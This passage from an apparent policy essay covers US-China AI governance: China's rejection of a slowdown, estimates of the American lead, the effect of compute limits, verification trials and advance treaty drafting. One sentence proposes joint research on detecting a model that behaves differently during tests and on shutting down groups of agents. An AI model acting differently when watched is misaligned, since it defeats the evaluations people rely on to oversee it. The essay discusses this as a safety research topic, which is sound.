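Beijing is concerned about safety but rejects an American plan to slow down. A government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's September proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The party newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

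The accusation is partly self-serving, but Amodei does want to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. For Beijing, that means accepting limits on its models and chips for no obvious benefit except safety. The Toda Peace Institute argues that governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies, and wants a UN process on verification and a certifying body with wider legitimacy. That might make the rules easier for China to accept, but Chatham House thinks large forums that need consensus are too slow for an emergency. They are better suited to agreeing on terms and warning signs beforehand.

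### Would slowing down help China?

Many American officials and companies think so. According to Alberto, Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead so they can shape the rules.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think a US slowdown would narrow the American lead less than most people expect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers held back each release for longer, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy, and the true gap might not shrink.

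Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2).

These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese developers can still learn from research papers, leaks and stolen secrets when no new model is released. Delaying releases also doesn't slow a company's in-house use of its models to speed up its own research. But the argument weakens the claim that any American safety rule would give China the lead, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement.

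In the think tank IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the United States should extend its AI lead over China to buy time for managing risks and gain influence in negotiations. They also want it to develop technology that would let two countries verify an agreement without trusting each other. Extending the lead could make that technology harder to use, because China may not believe that a country trying to widen its lead will ever agree to stop.

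### What a national body can do alone

A testing centre can publish its methods without a treaty. It can keep the test questions secret and still explain how it chose them, how many attempts each model had and what counted as success. Allied institutes could then repeat the test, and a rival could see that the results weren't written for a trade negotiation. CAISI can't do this while the White House stops it from publishing.

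A government can also keep its scientists talking to their counterparts in rival countries. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share some AI research. Useful subjects might include how to detect a model that behaves differently during tests, or how to shut down a group of agents. The scientists should not share details of new attack methods or more efficient ways to train models. Governments should give them written permission to keep meeting during diplomatic disputes, when misunderstandings are most likely.

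The centre can start testing verification methods at home. For example, its staff could hide 20 practice training runs in domestic data centres and ask inspectors to find them. If the inspectors find ten, the chance of detecting a hidden run is about 50% under those conditions, and probably lower against a state that is trying hard to hide its runs. Repeated trials before anyone signs an agreement would show whether the method is good enough to rely on.

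Diplomats can draft that agreement in advance too. Chatham House points to the 2016 Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a draft years before governments were ready to accept it, so they could agree quickly when the politics changed. A draft AI agreement could settle who inspects, what inspectors may see and what happens after a violation, while leaving the capability limits blank.

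Finally, a testing centre should be precise about who is ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how large it is and how long it will last. For example, the British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 is evidence that the strongest closed models lead in one kind of hacking on one test. It doesn't show which country has the better hospitals, factories or armed forces. If officials use it to claim that China is about to overtake, or can never catch up, ministers may drop precautions for no good reason.
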